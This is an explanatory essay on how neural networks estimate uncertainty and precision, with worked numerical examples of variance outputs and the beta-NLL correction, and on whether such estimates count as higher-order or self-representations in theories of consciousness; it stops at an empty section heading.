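# Learned uncertainty and precision in artificial neural networks, and whether any of it is about the network itself

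## What it means for an uncertainty estimate to be about the network itself

Artificial neural networks are programs that learn from examples to turn an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Many of them also estimate how much a user can trust the output. The estimate may be a probability attached to the label, a second output that gives an expected error, or the disagreement among several networks trained on the same task. Engineers use these estimates to decide, for instance, when a person should check a case. The estimates also interest some philosophers and cognitive scientists because, according to several theories of consciousness, a conscious mind must represent its own states. A network's estimate of its own reliability may be a simple example of such a representation, depending on what the estimate is about.

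A network that classifies handwritten digits might receive a blurred image and output a probability of 0.5 for "3" and 0.5 for "8". The blur may make the pixels fit both digits, so that no reader could do better, in which case the 0.5 describes the image. Or the network may have been poorly trained on digits of this kind and would recognise the same image as a 3 with more practice, in which case the 0.5 results from a gap in the network. The output alone can't distinguish these cases, because it is identical in both.

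In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) studied this problem with a dataset called Dirty-MNIST, which adds artificial images that resemble more than one digit to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks on it and then tested them on both digits and pictures of clothing, which belong to no digit class. They measured confidence by the entropy of the output probabilities, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has the same share. Entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. For the clothing it ranged from low to high, and it differed among networks with the same training data. A network can therefore be confident about an image unlike anything it was trained on, and when it isn't confident, entropy doesn't show whether the image is ambiguous or unfamiliar. Entropy stayed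 roughly the same when networks were trained on larger portions of Dirty-MNIST, which is consistent with it depending on the images. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) calls the combination of clean digits, ambiguous digits and clothing the primary community standard for testing networks that are supposed to distinguish these two causes of uncertainty.

### Variance, precision and calibration in numbers

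Suppose a network predicts the noon temperature from the morning's readings. On four days with the same morning readings, it predicts 20 degrees, and the noon temperatures are 17, 19, 21 and 23. A prediction error is the difference between what a network predicted and what it received or computed, so the errors are −3, −1, +1 and +3. Their squares (9, 1, 1 and 9) average to 5. Because the errors average to zero, this is also the variance of the temperatures, which is their mean squared distance from their own mean. Precision is the inverse of variance, so here it is 1/5, or 0.2. In a second town the four noon temperatures are 19, 21, 19 and 21, which gives a variance of 1 and a precision of 1.

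High precision marks a signal as reliable and gives it more weight. If a system multiplies each error by its precision, a two-degree miss counts as 0.4 in the first town and 2 in the second. The standard training method for networks that output a variance does nearly the same thing. It divides each prediction error by the variance the network currently predicts, as Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*.

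If the network instead predicts 22 in the first town, the errors become −5, −3, −1 and +1, and the mean squared error rises to 9. The scatter of the temperatures accounts for 5 of that 9, and the network's being two degrees off accounts for the other 4. More days of data could teach the network to predict 20, which would remove the 4 and leave the 5. The 5 comes from *data noise*, which no further training on the same inputs would remove. *Model ignorance* is uncertainty due to what the network has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Here it is the uncertainty over whether the prediction is two degrees off, or five, or not at all. The technical literature calls data noise aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) and model ignorance epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge).

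A network that outputs 9 as its expected squared error would be correct about its own performance, but 9 would also be correct for a network that makes the best possible predictions in a town with more changeable weather.

The word "variance" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to variation in the weather or to the spread of the network's beliefs about the weather. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), by Bickford Smith and colleagues, uses decision theory to separate the two. Given a set of beliefs about an outcome, the best single guess under squared error is the mean of those beliefs, and the expected loss from that guess is their variance. This expected loss is subjective, because the beliefs may not match the process that generates the data. A network's variance, its measured error and the scatter in the data are therefore separate quantities. Bickford Smith and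 colleagues argue that much of the machine-learning literature conflates them because it has only two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for all three.

Probabilities can be checked against the facts by measuring calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and the observed frequency of correct answers. Among images that a calibrated network labels with probability 0.7, about 70 in 100 labels are correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single failure is little evidence about it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two photographs that an image classifier got wrong with certainties of about 83 and 88 per cent. Even a calibrated network can be wrong 17 times in 100 at a certainty of 83 per cent.

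Calibration also doesn't separate the two causes of low confidence. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.5 to a hundred blurred digits and to a hundred legible but unfamiliar ones, and gets half of each group right. It is perfectly calibrated, even though its low confidence comes from noise in the first group and ignorance in the second. This matters for language models, programs that generate text by predicting the next word or word fragment. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, observe that researchers mostly judge these models' uncertainty estimates by calibration against correct answers, which is enough for deciding whether to accept an answer but doesn't identify the source of the doubt.

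Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a coin to show why one probability cannot represent both kinds of uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin and treats every possible bias as equally likely. After three heads in a row, the first person still says 1/2, but the second, following the rules of probability, now says 4/5.

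### What has to stay fixed

Whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance depends on how the problem is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes of points that overlap when a learner has only one measurement of each point. In the region of overlap, no amount of data can settle which class a point belongs to. A second measurement separates the classes, so the learner can now learn to distinguish points where it previously faced noise, but it needs more data because the richer problem is harder to fit. In the temperature example, if wind direction caused part of the scatter, adding a wind gauge would turn part of the 5 into model ignorance. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise points out that, in practice, measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that people regard as irreducible.

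Even a coin toss, the textbook example of chance, would be more predictable to someone with a full physical description of the coin. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on which experiments are available. For example, a language model can remove some of its uncertainty about an ambiguous request if it may ask the user a question, but not if it must answer at once.

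Whether uncertainty counts as reducible also depends on the class of models. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model, one that tracks more hidden variables, can in principle resolve what a simpler model treats as irreducible noise. The distinction is less clear when a model is too simple for the data it already has. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* gives the example of a linear model of a nonlinear process, where some error remains even with infinite data. Some researchers count this error as aleatoric because no amount of data would remove it, and others as epistemic because a better class of models would.

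Whether an uncertainty estimate is about the network depends less on the estimate's label than on where the error comes from. If a network is too simple for its task, the resulting error is the network's own, as is error from too little training data. The useful contrast is therefore between both of these and the noise that remains in the data when the inputs are held fixed. The boundary shifts, but the contrast is still meaningful because, for a particular trained network with a given architecture and inputs, there is a fact about how much of its error another network with the same inputs could avoid.

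### Why philosophers care

Higher-order theories of consciousness start from the observation that people can perceive and want things unconsciously, like the driver who "comes to" after miles of steering on autopilot. According to *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Carruthers and Gennaro 2026), these theories hold that a state is conscious when the same mind has a higher-order representation of it. Seeing red is a first-order state because it represents something in the world, while the thought that one is seeing red is a higher-order state because it represents the seeing. Self-representational theories, also called same-order theories, deny that the two are independent and hold that a conscious state represents both the world and itself. It does so either because a single state has both contents or because one part of a complex state represents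 another part. A state that represents itself, among other things, is a *reflexive state*.

Uncertainty is relevant here because reliability is one of the most obvious things for a higher-order state to represent. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) describes a theory in which a monitoring mechanism in the brain assesses the strength, and potentially the reliability, of a perceptual state. On this theory, the state's content becomes conscious when the assessment passes a threshold. Described this way, the mechanism sounds like something an engineer could build, or may already have built for other reasons.

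It is less clear how much would follow, because accounts of higher-order theories differ in strength. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents awareness of a state as necessary for that state to be conscious. Peters and Azimi Asrari describe the theories as making the higher-order representation sufficient as well. Only the stronger claim could let someone infer consciousness from a reliability estimate, and even then the estimate would have to represent the right sort of state of the system, rather than a property of the input such as how blurred an image is.

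### Four questions for any mechanism

To test whether an uncertainty estimate is about the network itself, we can separate data noise from the network's own error and see which one the estimate tracks. Ordinary benchmarks are poor for this. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that output entropy mixes the two, and that standard image sets without ambiguous pictures hide this. A proper test needs noisy inputs on which the network predicts as well as possible, and clean inputs on which it predicts badly.

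An uncertainty estimate's name doesn't show what it measures, so the estimate has to be tested. Seitzer and colleagues trained a network on a smooth wave with almost no noise, using a variance output meant to measure data noise. The predicted variance was high where the network fitted the wave badly. Formulas meant to split uncertainty into its two kinds also have trouble separating them. The ICLR Blogposts essay reports that Mucsányi and colleagues compared the two resulting estimates across twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so both estimates put inputs in nearly the same order. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that widely used separation methods are fundamentally incomplete.

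An uncertainty estimate can be a state of the running network or a number that an analyst computes from outside. Mukhoti and colleagues' remedy is the second kind. After training, they fit a statistical summary of the network's internal features for each digit class, then measure how well a new image's features match it. With suitable constraints on training, this measure separates clothing from digits far better than entropy does. But the classifier doesn't use it, so deleting the summary would leave every label the same. Similarly, the disagreement among several separately trained networks is available only to someone who runs them all and compares the results.

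Neuroscientists face the same risk. Peters and Azimi Asrari discuss methods that estimate the noise in brain scans. They warn that these methods measure noise in voxels, the scanner's units of volume, and are unlikely to resemble how the brain monitors itself. An analyst can learn a lot about a system's reliability even if the system has no representation of it.

*Does the network itself use the estimate as a sign of reliability?* Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention that a learner could use knowledge of its own ignorance to decline to answer, or to seek out data that would reduce that ignorance. But if a separate program applies a cut-off to the number, that program is using the estimate, not the network. It is also not enough for the estimate to have some effect inside the network. The variance output in Seitzer and colleagues' example affects how strongly each error corrects the network during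 training, but after training the network would predict the same temperature or position without it. And a number that strengthens or weakens a signal might reflect the signal's relevance to the task rather than its reliability. The most telling evidence would come from changing the estimate while leaving the signal alone, and seeing whether the network then treats the signal as more or less reliable.

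An uncertainty estimate can be part of the state whose reliability it gives, or it can belong to a separate state. In the digit classifier, the ten output probabilities are both the answer and the confidence in it, so changing the confidence requires changing the probabilities that make up the answer. A reflexive state would have roughly this structure, although one can also read the ten numbers as being only about the digit. A variance output is a second number alongside the prediction, and it can be badly wrong even when the prediction is excellent.

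People seem to have something like the second arrangement. Peters and Azimi Asrari cite work by Winter and Peters on central and peripheral vision, in which simple errors in how much uncertainty the visual system expects could explain mismatches between confidence and accuracy. An estimate that can be wrong independently of its target fits the higher-order description fairly naturally. A reflexive state would need a closer tie between the estimate and what it estimates, and self-representational theorists disagree about how close.

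## Three views of what learned uncertainty represents

When a weather network outputs "20 degrees, with a variance of 5", the 5 can be read in three ways. On the world-directed view, it describes the weather. On the higher-order view, it describes the network's own forecast. On the reflexive view, it is part of a larger model that includes itself among the things it describes. All three views have defenders, although most of them developed their arguments for brains rather than artificial networks.

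### Uncertainty as a description of the world

Machine-learning researchers usually present the variance output as a measure of data noise, and a simple argument supports this view. The weather network's training data consist of morning readings and noon temperatures, none of which are about the network. If the network learns that temperatures have a variance of 5 in one town and 1 in another, it has learned a fact about the towns, just as it has when it learns their average temperatures.

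A defender of this view can also explain why Seitzer and colleagues' network gave a high variance where it fitted the wave badly. The variance may still have been an estimate of the noise in the data, even though it was wrong.

Denison (2017) offers another argument, from human perception. *Precision, Not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience* argues that the uncertainty in what people see belongs to the perceptual representation and exists before any judgement about it. The paper replies to the philosopher John Morrison, who holds that perceptual experiences assign degrees of confidence. Someone looking at a tablecloth by candlelight may be very confident that it is red and not blue, but unsure whether it is scarlet or crimson. The experience is the same in both cases, so the difference in confidence must come from the question. According to Denison, confidence requires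 representing the perceptual information, specifying a question about it, specifying the possible answers, and giving each answer a probability, while the experience requires only the first of these steps.

On this account, the experience itself varies in precision, which Denison defines as how well a perceiver can tell apart different values of a feature. If we picture the brain's response to a tilted line as a curve over all possible tilts, a narrower curve means higher precision. A low but narrow curve would represent a line that the viewer barely sees but whose tilt is clear. This definition is close to the statistical one, since the width of the curve reflects its variance, though Denison also takes the strength of the signal into account.

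Denison doesn't think people experience such a curve as a set of probabilities. A black dot seen without glasses and a real smudge seen with them can produce the same representation and the same experience. It would be odd to read the smudge's fading edge as a falling probability that the ink is there, because the ink does extend that far. Another example is the Necker cube, a line drawing that fits two viewpoints about equally well. If people experienced the probabilities, they would see both versions with 50 per cent confidence in each, but they see one at a time and feel certain of it.

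This account suits the world-directed view because the uncertainty is already in the shape of the representation of the line, so no second state has to represent it. But a curve can have a width without representing that width, just as a photograph can be blurred without depicting blur. One answer, from *Precision and perceptual clarity* (2021), is that experiences carry information about precision in the way they represent things in the world.

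In *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization*, Morrison replies that most of the disagreement with Denison is about terminology. The two real disputes are whether perception sorts things into categories automatically and whether a blurry perception of a sharp image differs intrinsically from a sharp perception of a blurry image. The dispute about blur resembles the problem with the digit classifier. If the two perceptions are identical, as Denison's example of the dot and the smudge implies, nothing in them shows whether the blur comes from the eye or the image.

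Denison makes no claims about artificial systems. By the paper's definitions, though, the variance a network predicts for a temperature would be closer to precision, because it gives one spread along a continuous scale. A digit classifier's ten probabilities would be closer to confidence, because someone has already specified the ten possible answers.

### Uncertainty as a higher-order state

If the representation of a line's tilt is noisy, the brain may also have a separate representation of how noisy it is. Peters and Azimi Asrari propose that the brain forms this higher-order representation much as it perceives the world, by combining current evidence with expectations. The current evidence is a momentary estimate of the noise in the first-order representation, and the expectation is what the brain has learned about how noisy such representations usually are. They combine the two with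 Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

p(uncertainty | estimate) ∝ p(estimate | uncertainty) × p(uncertainty)

"Uncertainty" is the actual noise in the first-order representation, "estimate" is the momentary higher-order estimate of that noise, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the noise is either high or low, and the momentary estimate is right 80 per cent of the time. If the brain expects high noise in 20 per cent of cases, perhaps because the object is at the centre of the visual field, an estimate of "high" raises the probability of high noise only to 0.5. If it expects high noise in 60 per cent of cases, perhaps because the object is at the edge, the same estimate raises the probability to about 0.86. Mistaken expectations could therefore produce the mismatches between confidence and accuracy that Winter and Peters studied. Peters and Azimi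 Asrari add that even a system that doesn't follow Bayes' rule would need some benchmark for whether its current uncertainty is large or small.

Peters and Azimi Asrari set a high standard of evidence for showing that people monitor their own uncertainty. Van Bergen and colleagues developed a way to estimate, from scans of the visual cortex, how uncertain a person's representation of a tilt is. People's choices were more variable when this uncertainty was high, and the researchers concluded that people monitor and use their own uncertainty. Peters and Azimi Asrari reply that the results show only that first-order uncertainty affects decisions. A noisy representation would make choices more variable even if nothing in the brain kept track of the noise. To show monitoring, an experimenter would have to measure the person's estimate of the noise separately from the noise itself.

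Peters and Azimi Asrari use artificial networks mainly as research tools in their paper. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, on brain scans of people who were learning to shift their own brain activity towards a target that nobody had described to them. The model's learned noise distributions captured some of the differences in how well individuals did the task. Peters and Azimi Asrari treat this as a possible way to study the brain's expectations about its own noise, and do not claim that the diffusion model is aware of anything.

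People often realise that they have pressed the wrong button as soon as they have pressed it. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, examine what kind of system could do this. In what they call a first-order model, the same internal state produces both the decision and the confidence in it. (This is a different use of "first-order" from the one that describes a state as representing the world.)

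Suppose a viewer has to judge whether a stimulus is moving left or right. The motion produces an internal number that averages −1 for left and +1 for right, with random noise of standard deviation 1, and the viewer answers "right" whenever the number is above zero. If the number is 0.2, the viewer answers "right", and Bayes' rule gives that answer a probability of about 0.6. The probability gets closer to 0.5 as the number approaches zero, but it never falls below 0.5, because "left" is more probable only when the number is negative, and the viewer then answers "left". Detecting an error means giving one's own answer a probability below 0.5, so a system of this kind can't detect its own errors.

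In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, the decision and the confidence depend on two separate numbers, whose noise may be partly shared. The part of the system that computes confidence has no direct access to the number behind the decision. It infers whether the decision was right from its own number, from the answer given, and from its beliefs about the noise in both numbers. If d is the true direction, a is the answer and X is the confidence number, the calculation is:

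p(d | X, a) ∝ p(d | X) × p(a | X, d)

Suppose the viewer has answered "right" but the confidence number, which is equally noisy, is −1.5. Based on that number alone, the probability that "right" is correct is about 0.05. The answer is also evidence, because a viewer with this much noise is correct about 84 per cent of the time. If the noise in the two numbers is independent, including the answer raises the probability to about 0.21, so the answer was still probably wrong. If the two numbers are equally noisy and perfectly correlated, the model reduces to the first-order one and can no longer detect errors.

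A system can also detect a mistake without a second-order calculation if it receives more evidence after it acts. Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model adds this new evidence to the number that produced the decision. If that number was 0.2 and the new evidence is −1.2, the probability that "right" was correct falls to about 0.12. But no system with a single shared state can detect an error using only the evidence on which it acted.

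Some behaviour that looks like self-monitoring therefore doesn't show which design a system has. For example, as stimuli get clearer, people typically become more confident in their correct answers and less confident in their wrong ones. All three models produce this pattern. Only the second-order model treats the system's own action as evidence, so it predicts that confidence will distinguish right answers from wrong ones better after people respond than before. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues that found this difference when participants judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied.

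Fleming and Daw describe second-order confidence as computationally equivalent to judging someone else's performance. This confidence is about the decision process, and it can be wrong when the decision is right. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex can discriminate visual stimuli well above chance but are poor at judging whether they did well on a given trial. The model is about human decisions, but its mathematics doesn't rule out use in an artificial network.

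A much simpler signal might also count as higher-order. Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that this is true of reward prediction errors, which give the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it received. To pass Shea's test, a signal must have correctness conditions that involve the content of another representation. A remark that the price on a tag is lower than last week would pass, whereas a remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer would not, because it is about the representation but not its content.

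Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found neurons in the midbrain that appear to signal such errors. The neurons fire more when a monkey receives juice unexpectedly, don't respond when the juice arrives as expected, and fire less when expected juice fails to arrive. If the animal expects four drops for an action and receives six, the error is +2. On Shea's account, this signal indicates that the expectation was too low by 2 and also instructs the system to raise it proportionately. Both contents are about another representation, the expectation. The animal doesn't need a concept of expectation for this, because the signal only needs to have conditions under which it is correct.

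Shea's argument suggests that a higher-order representation may need very little machinery, although a reward prediction error is not an estimate of uncertainty. The learning method that uses these errors came from computer science, so one could apply the test to artificial learners too. Whether a variance output passes depends on what would make it correct. If it has to match the expected squared error of the network's own prediction, it seems to pass, because the content of that prediction matters. No other representation is involved if it only has to match the scatter of the temperatures.

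### Precision in a system that models itself

The reflexive view comes from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain has a layered model of the causes of its sensory input. Each layer predicts the activity of the one below, and prediction errors travel upwards, weighted by their precision. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* compares these errors with Shea's example and notes that they are still hypothetical, whereas neuroscientists have found reward prediction errors in the brain. Active inference, a version of predictive processing that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, holds that organisms also reduce prediction errors by acting to make their predictions come true. Rorot's (2021) review of this work, *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, proposes that the precision and complexity of the brain's model are the minimal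 components of conscious experience.

In *‘Seeing the Dark’*, Limanowski and Friston (2018) use the brain's need to estimate precision to explain a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Most experience is *transparent*, meaning that people seem to be in direct contact with the world, as when they look through a window without noticing the glass. Experience is *opaque* when people can notice that their own mind is constructing it, as in a dream that the dreamer knows to be a dream. The paper proposes that opacity arises when higher layers predict both the content of lower layers and the precision of the errors there. These precision predictions change how much weight the errors receive, and Limanowski and Friston regard this reweighting as a mental action that amounts to introspective attention. A brain that can expect one of its own percepts to be imprecise can treat that percept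 as possibly wrong.

They exclude purely local adjustments, such as the way sensory neurons adapt to contrast, because no higher layer has to predict the precision. By the same reasoning, an artificial network that only rescaled signals within a layer would not qualify.

Limanowski and Friston also argue that this kind of self-monitoring has a limit. A plan of action already includes an expectation of how precise its consequences will be. To place confidence in the plan itself, the system would need a plan about plans, then a plan about that one, and so on without end. They conclude that people's beliefs about what they are doing are always transparent. When the eyes jump from one point to another, for example, the brain suppresses the apparent motion of the scene, and a person can't choose to see it. Their only remark about artificial systems is that a better understanding of these processes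 may guide the development of "synthetic consciousness".

Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, makes the stronger claim that consciousness depends on a system's estimate of how predictable the outcomes of its own actions are. The estimate concerns outcomes that keep the organism in the states it needs or prefers, and it covers many timescales. Someone watering a plant expects water to come out of the can now and the plant to grow over the coming months. If a musician progresses more slowly than expected on a difficult piece, the estimate falls, and Deane thinks the musician experiences this as a bad feeling that encourages a switch to an easier task. In depersonalisation disorder, which can make the world look flat and unreal, the estimate falls across all situations, and the system treats itself as unable to make anything happen.

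Deane calls this estimate "subjective valuation", partly because a system can be over- or underconfident in it. The estimate concerns how well the system's own model of action fits the world, so it is about the system in a way that an estimate of blur need not be. Deane intends the account to help determine which other biological or artificial systems are conscious. The proposed evidence is a complex form of sensory attenuation, in which a system filters out sensations that its own movements cause. This filtering may be why people can't tickle themselves.

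In *A beautiful loop*, Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025) argue most explicitly that controlling precision can involve a system representing itself. They set out three conditions for consciousness. First, the system has a world model, which determines what it can know or act on. Second, inferences compete to enter this model, and only those that coherently reduce long-term uncertainty succeed. Third, the system repeatedly shares the resulting beliefs among all its parts, which they call epistemic depth. They argue that because of this loop, the world model contains the knowledge that it exists. They distinguish this from self-consciousness, since the model knows itself "non-locally".

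They formalize the idea with a *hyper-model* that controls precision. An ordinary layer might estimate the precision of the errors from the layer below, but the hyper-model's internal states encode and control the weighting rules for every layer. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as tracking which layers to trust, how strongly to weight certain errors, and how to reconfigure itself to keep the whole system coherent. In fog, for instance, it might give less weight to errors from vision and more to expectations from memory. *Awareness of being* explains epistemic depth partly by how far a system recursively models its own capacity to know. In Fleming and Daw's model, by contrast, confidence is about a decision and need not also be about the confidence computation.

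Laukkonen and colleagues liken the flexibility provided by the hyper-model to general intelligence, and other researchers have applied their theory to AI. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* proposes that epistemic depth could make AI systems safer by preventing any one subsystem from committing too strongly to a narrow objective. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) questions whether current AI systems have enough recursion for epistemic depth, since their networks are largely feed-forward, passing signals from input to output without looping back. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), which uses the theory as a test case without judging whether it is correct, treats the three conditions as jointly necessary. If they are, a network that learned a precision for every layer would still need the competition and the loop.

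### Where the views part

The views disagree mainly about what the estimate describes, and so about what would make it correct. Suppose the weather network trains for another month and its forecasts improve, while the weather stays just as changeable. On the world-directed view, a variance that was correct before the extra training is still correct. On the higher-order view, it is now too high, because the forecast it describes has become more reliable. On the reflexive view, the estimate must also cover how the system judges reliability, so a change in that process could make the estimate wrong even if the forecasts stayed the same.

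The views also place the estimate in different parts of the system. Denison places precision in the perceptual representation. Fleming and Daw base confidence on a separate variable that is only partly correlated with the one behind the decision. The hyper-model spans every layer. Different designs can produce similar patterns of confidence, so an experimenter would have to look inside a network to find out which arrangement it has.

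How an uncertainty estimate is used matters less to the world-directed view, because a forecast of changeable weather is about the weather whether or not anyone acts on it. Fleming and Daw's system uses its estimate to judge a decision it has already made, and can then reverse that decision. In the reflexive accounts, the estimate helps to control the processing that it describes. Limanowski and Friston require predictions of precision to change the weight of errors in lower layers, and in Deane's account the estimate affects which action the system chooses next.

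The last difference between the views is whether the uncertainty estimate and its target are one state or two. Denison's view needs only one, because the spread is part of the representation. Fleming and Daw's view needs two, because a system can't detect an error from the evidence it already has unless its confidence can disagree with its decision. The reflexive view is harder to classify. A higher layer that predicts the precision of a lower one looks like a second state, and Limanowski and Friston's regress argument implies that a system can't place confidence in its own choice of action. Laukkonen and colleagues' claim that the world model knows itself therefore depends on treating the whole loop as a single state rather than many states that represent one another.

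## Networks that output a variance

A network trained to predict a variance has no correct variances to learn from. Weather records, for example, contain each day's noon temperature, but not how uncertain that temperature was in the morning. *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend, 1994) presented the method that is still standard. The network outputs a mean and a variance for each input, and learns both from the recorded outcomes alone.

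They assumed that outcomes scatter around the mean in a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, which is the same as making the negative logarithm of their probability as small as possible. For an outcome y, a mean output m and a variance output v, this *Gaussian negative log-likelihood* is:

loss = ½ × [(y − m)² / v + ln v + ln 2π]

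The first term is the squared prediction error divided by the variance, or equivalently multiplied by the precision. A large error adds less to the loss if the predicted variance is also large. With this term alone, the network could reduce its loss by predicting a very large variance for every input. The second term prevents this because it grows with the variance. The third is a constant and has no effect on training.

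The output unit for the variance applies an exponential function because a variance must be positive. It has its own layer of hidden units (units between a network's input and output), which receive the original input and the outputs of the hidden units that the network uses to compute the mean.

### What the variance output converges to

Suppose training adjusts the variance v while the mean m stays fixed. Let A be the average of (y − m)² over many outcomes for the same input. The slope of the average loss with respect to v is ½ × (1/v − A/v²), which is zero when v = A. The variance output therefore converges to the average squared error of the network's own mean. Nix and Weigend note that their update rule is equivalent to training a separate network with the squared errors as its targets.

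To see what this average contains, write each outcome as y = f + e, where f is the true mean and e is noise with an average of zero and a variance of s². Then:

(y − m)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)e + e²

The middle term averages to zero, because the noise does. This leaves:

v = s² + (f − m)²

The variance output converges to the variance of the data noise plus the square of the network's error in the mean. *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023) derives the same sum, and *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* splits the unsquared gap between target and output into the network's error and the noise.

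In the second town described earlier, the noon temperatures were 19, 21, 19 and 21, so the true mean is 20 and the noise variance is 1. If the network predicts 22, the squared errors are 9, 1, 9 and 1. They average to 5, which is the noise variance of 1 plus the squared error in the predicted mean, 2². Leaving out the constant, the average loss is about 1.3 with a variance output of 5 and 2.5 with a variance output of 1, so training pushes the variance output to 5. If later training corrects the predicted mean to 20, the average squared error falls to 1. A variance output of 5 now gives a loss of about 0.9 and an output of 1 gives 0.5, so the variance output falls to 1.

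In the first town, a network that correctly predicts 20 also outputs a variance of 5, all of it from the weather. The variance reflects the network's own error but doesn't separate it from noise. For some purposes, the total is enough. *A Framework for Variational Inference of Lightweight Bayesian Neural Networks* (Schodt, Merritt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that contacts a human operator when it is very uncertain.

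Nix and Weigend tested their method on data with known noise. They generated 1,000 points from a wavy curve, with more noise in some places than others. They then compared the network's predicted standard deviations (the square roots of its variances) with the sizes of its errors on 100,000 new points. The correlation was 0.548. The true noise levels would have given 0.584, so the network did almost as well as possible.

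The method's inventors also used measurements of a laser's intensity, where the only known noise was a small and roughly uniform rounding error. Because they already knew how much noise there was, they could use the variance output to measure the network's own error. The output was high, for example, around sudden changes in the oscillation, which they took to be places where the network modelled the laser poorly.

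Jiménez and colleagues generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. Their networks failed to learn the oscillations and greatly overestimated the data noise on the left.

The derivation also applies only where there are outcomes to learn from. For inputs unlike any in the training data, there are no squared errors to serve as targets, so the variance is only an extrapolation. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yi and Bessa, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which a network with a variance output is overconfident beyond the range of its data.

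Even within that range, the variance can be far too low. A large network can memorise its training outcomes, including their noise, which brings both its training errors and its variance output close to zero. Suppose a network in the second town has memorised a temperature of 21 for certain morning readings. Its training error is zero, but on new days with the same readings the temperature will be 19 or 21, and the average squared error will be 2. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that variance outputs shrank almost to zero in this way and gave extremely poor uncertainty estimates on new data. The outputs often still ranked the inputs in the right order, and multiplying them all by one constant, fitted to held-out data, restored the scale.

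Nix and Weigend had anticipated the problem. They split their data in half, trained the mean on one half, and then trained the variance on the other.

### How a high variance can hold back the mean

When both outputs train together, each data point pushes the mean output with a strength of (y − m)/v, so a point with a high predicted variance has little influence. Nix and Weigend considered this useful because it stops outliers in noisy regions from spoiling the fit elsewhere. But they warned that errors are large early in training because the network has learned little. The method then treats these errors as noise and gives the points little weight, so the network may never learn them. They recommended training the mean first, then the variance, then both together.

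Seitzer and colleagues trained networks to fit the wave 0.4 × sin(2πx), with noise that had a standard deviation of only 0.01. A network trained on squared error alone found the best possible fit within 100,000 updates, but one trained on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood still missed part of the wave after 10 million. The researchers tried other optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a network's weights), but none brought the root-mean-square error below 0.1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

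The network starts by fitting something close to a straight line through the wave, and the variance rises to match the errors. This state is fairly stable, because errors above and below the line pull it equally hard. Eventually the fit improves at one end, the variance shrinks there, and those points gain influence. If the variance at each point equals the squared error, a point with error e pulls the mean with a strength of e/e², or 1/e. Errors of 0.01 and 0.3 then have strengths of 100 and about 3. With squared error as the loss, the strengths would be 0.01 and 0.3.

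Seitzer and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to sampling the badly fitted points less often. By the end of training, the effective probability of drawing one of them was about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling. In a simulated task of predicting how an object would move, the points the network had effectively ignored were the most important, because they captured non-trivial physical interactions.

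Their corrected loss, called β-NLL, multiplies the loss for each point by a power of its predicted variance (leaving out the constant):

β-NLL = v^β × ½ × [(y − m)² / v + ln v]

Training treats the factor v^β as a fixed number, so the network can't reduce the loss by changing it. Each point now pushes the mean with a strength of (y − m)/v^(1−β). A β of 0 gives the original loss, and a β of 1 trains the mean exactly as squared error would. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with 0.5, which would make the errors of 0.01 and 0.3 push equally hard. In the object task, this reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about the same as the 0.0068 from squared error alone.

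It is unclear how often the failure occurs in practice. Jordahn and colleagues generally didn't see it in their experiments on molecules, face images and tables of data, where they trained each network until its mean stopped improving. They suggest that some earlier reports of the failure resulted from stopping training when the likelihood on validation data was best, when the mean may still be poor. In a physics application, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that the ordinary variance loss outperformed squared error, but warned that a network may account for poor means by predicting high variance.

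### Methods that protect the mean

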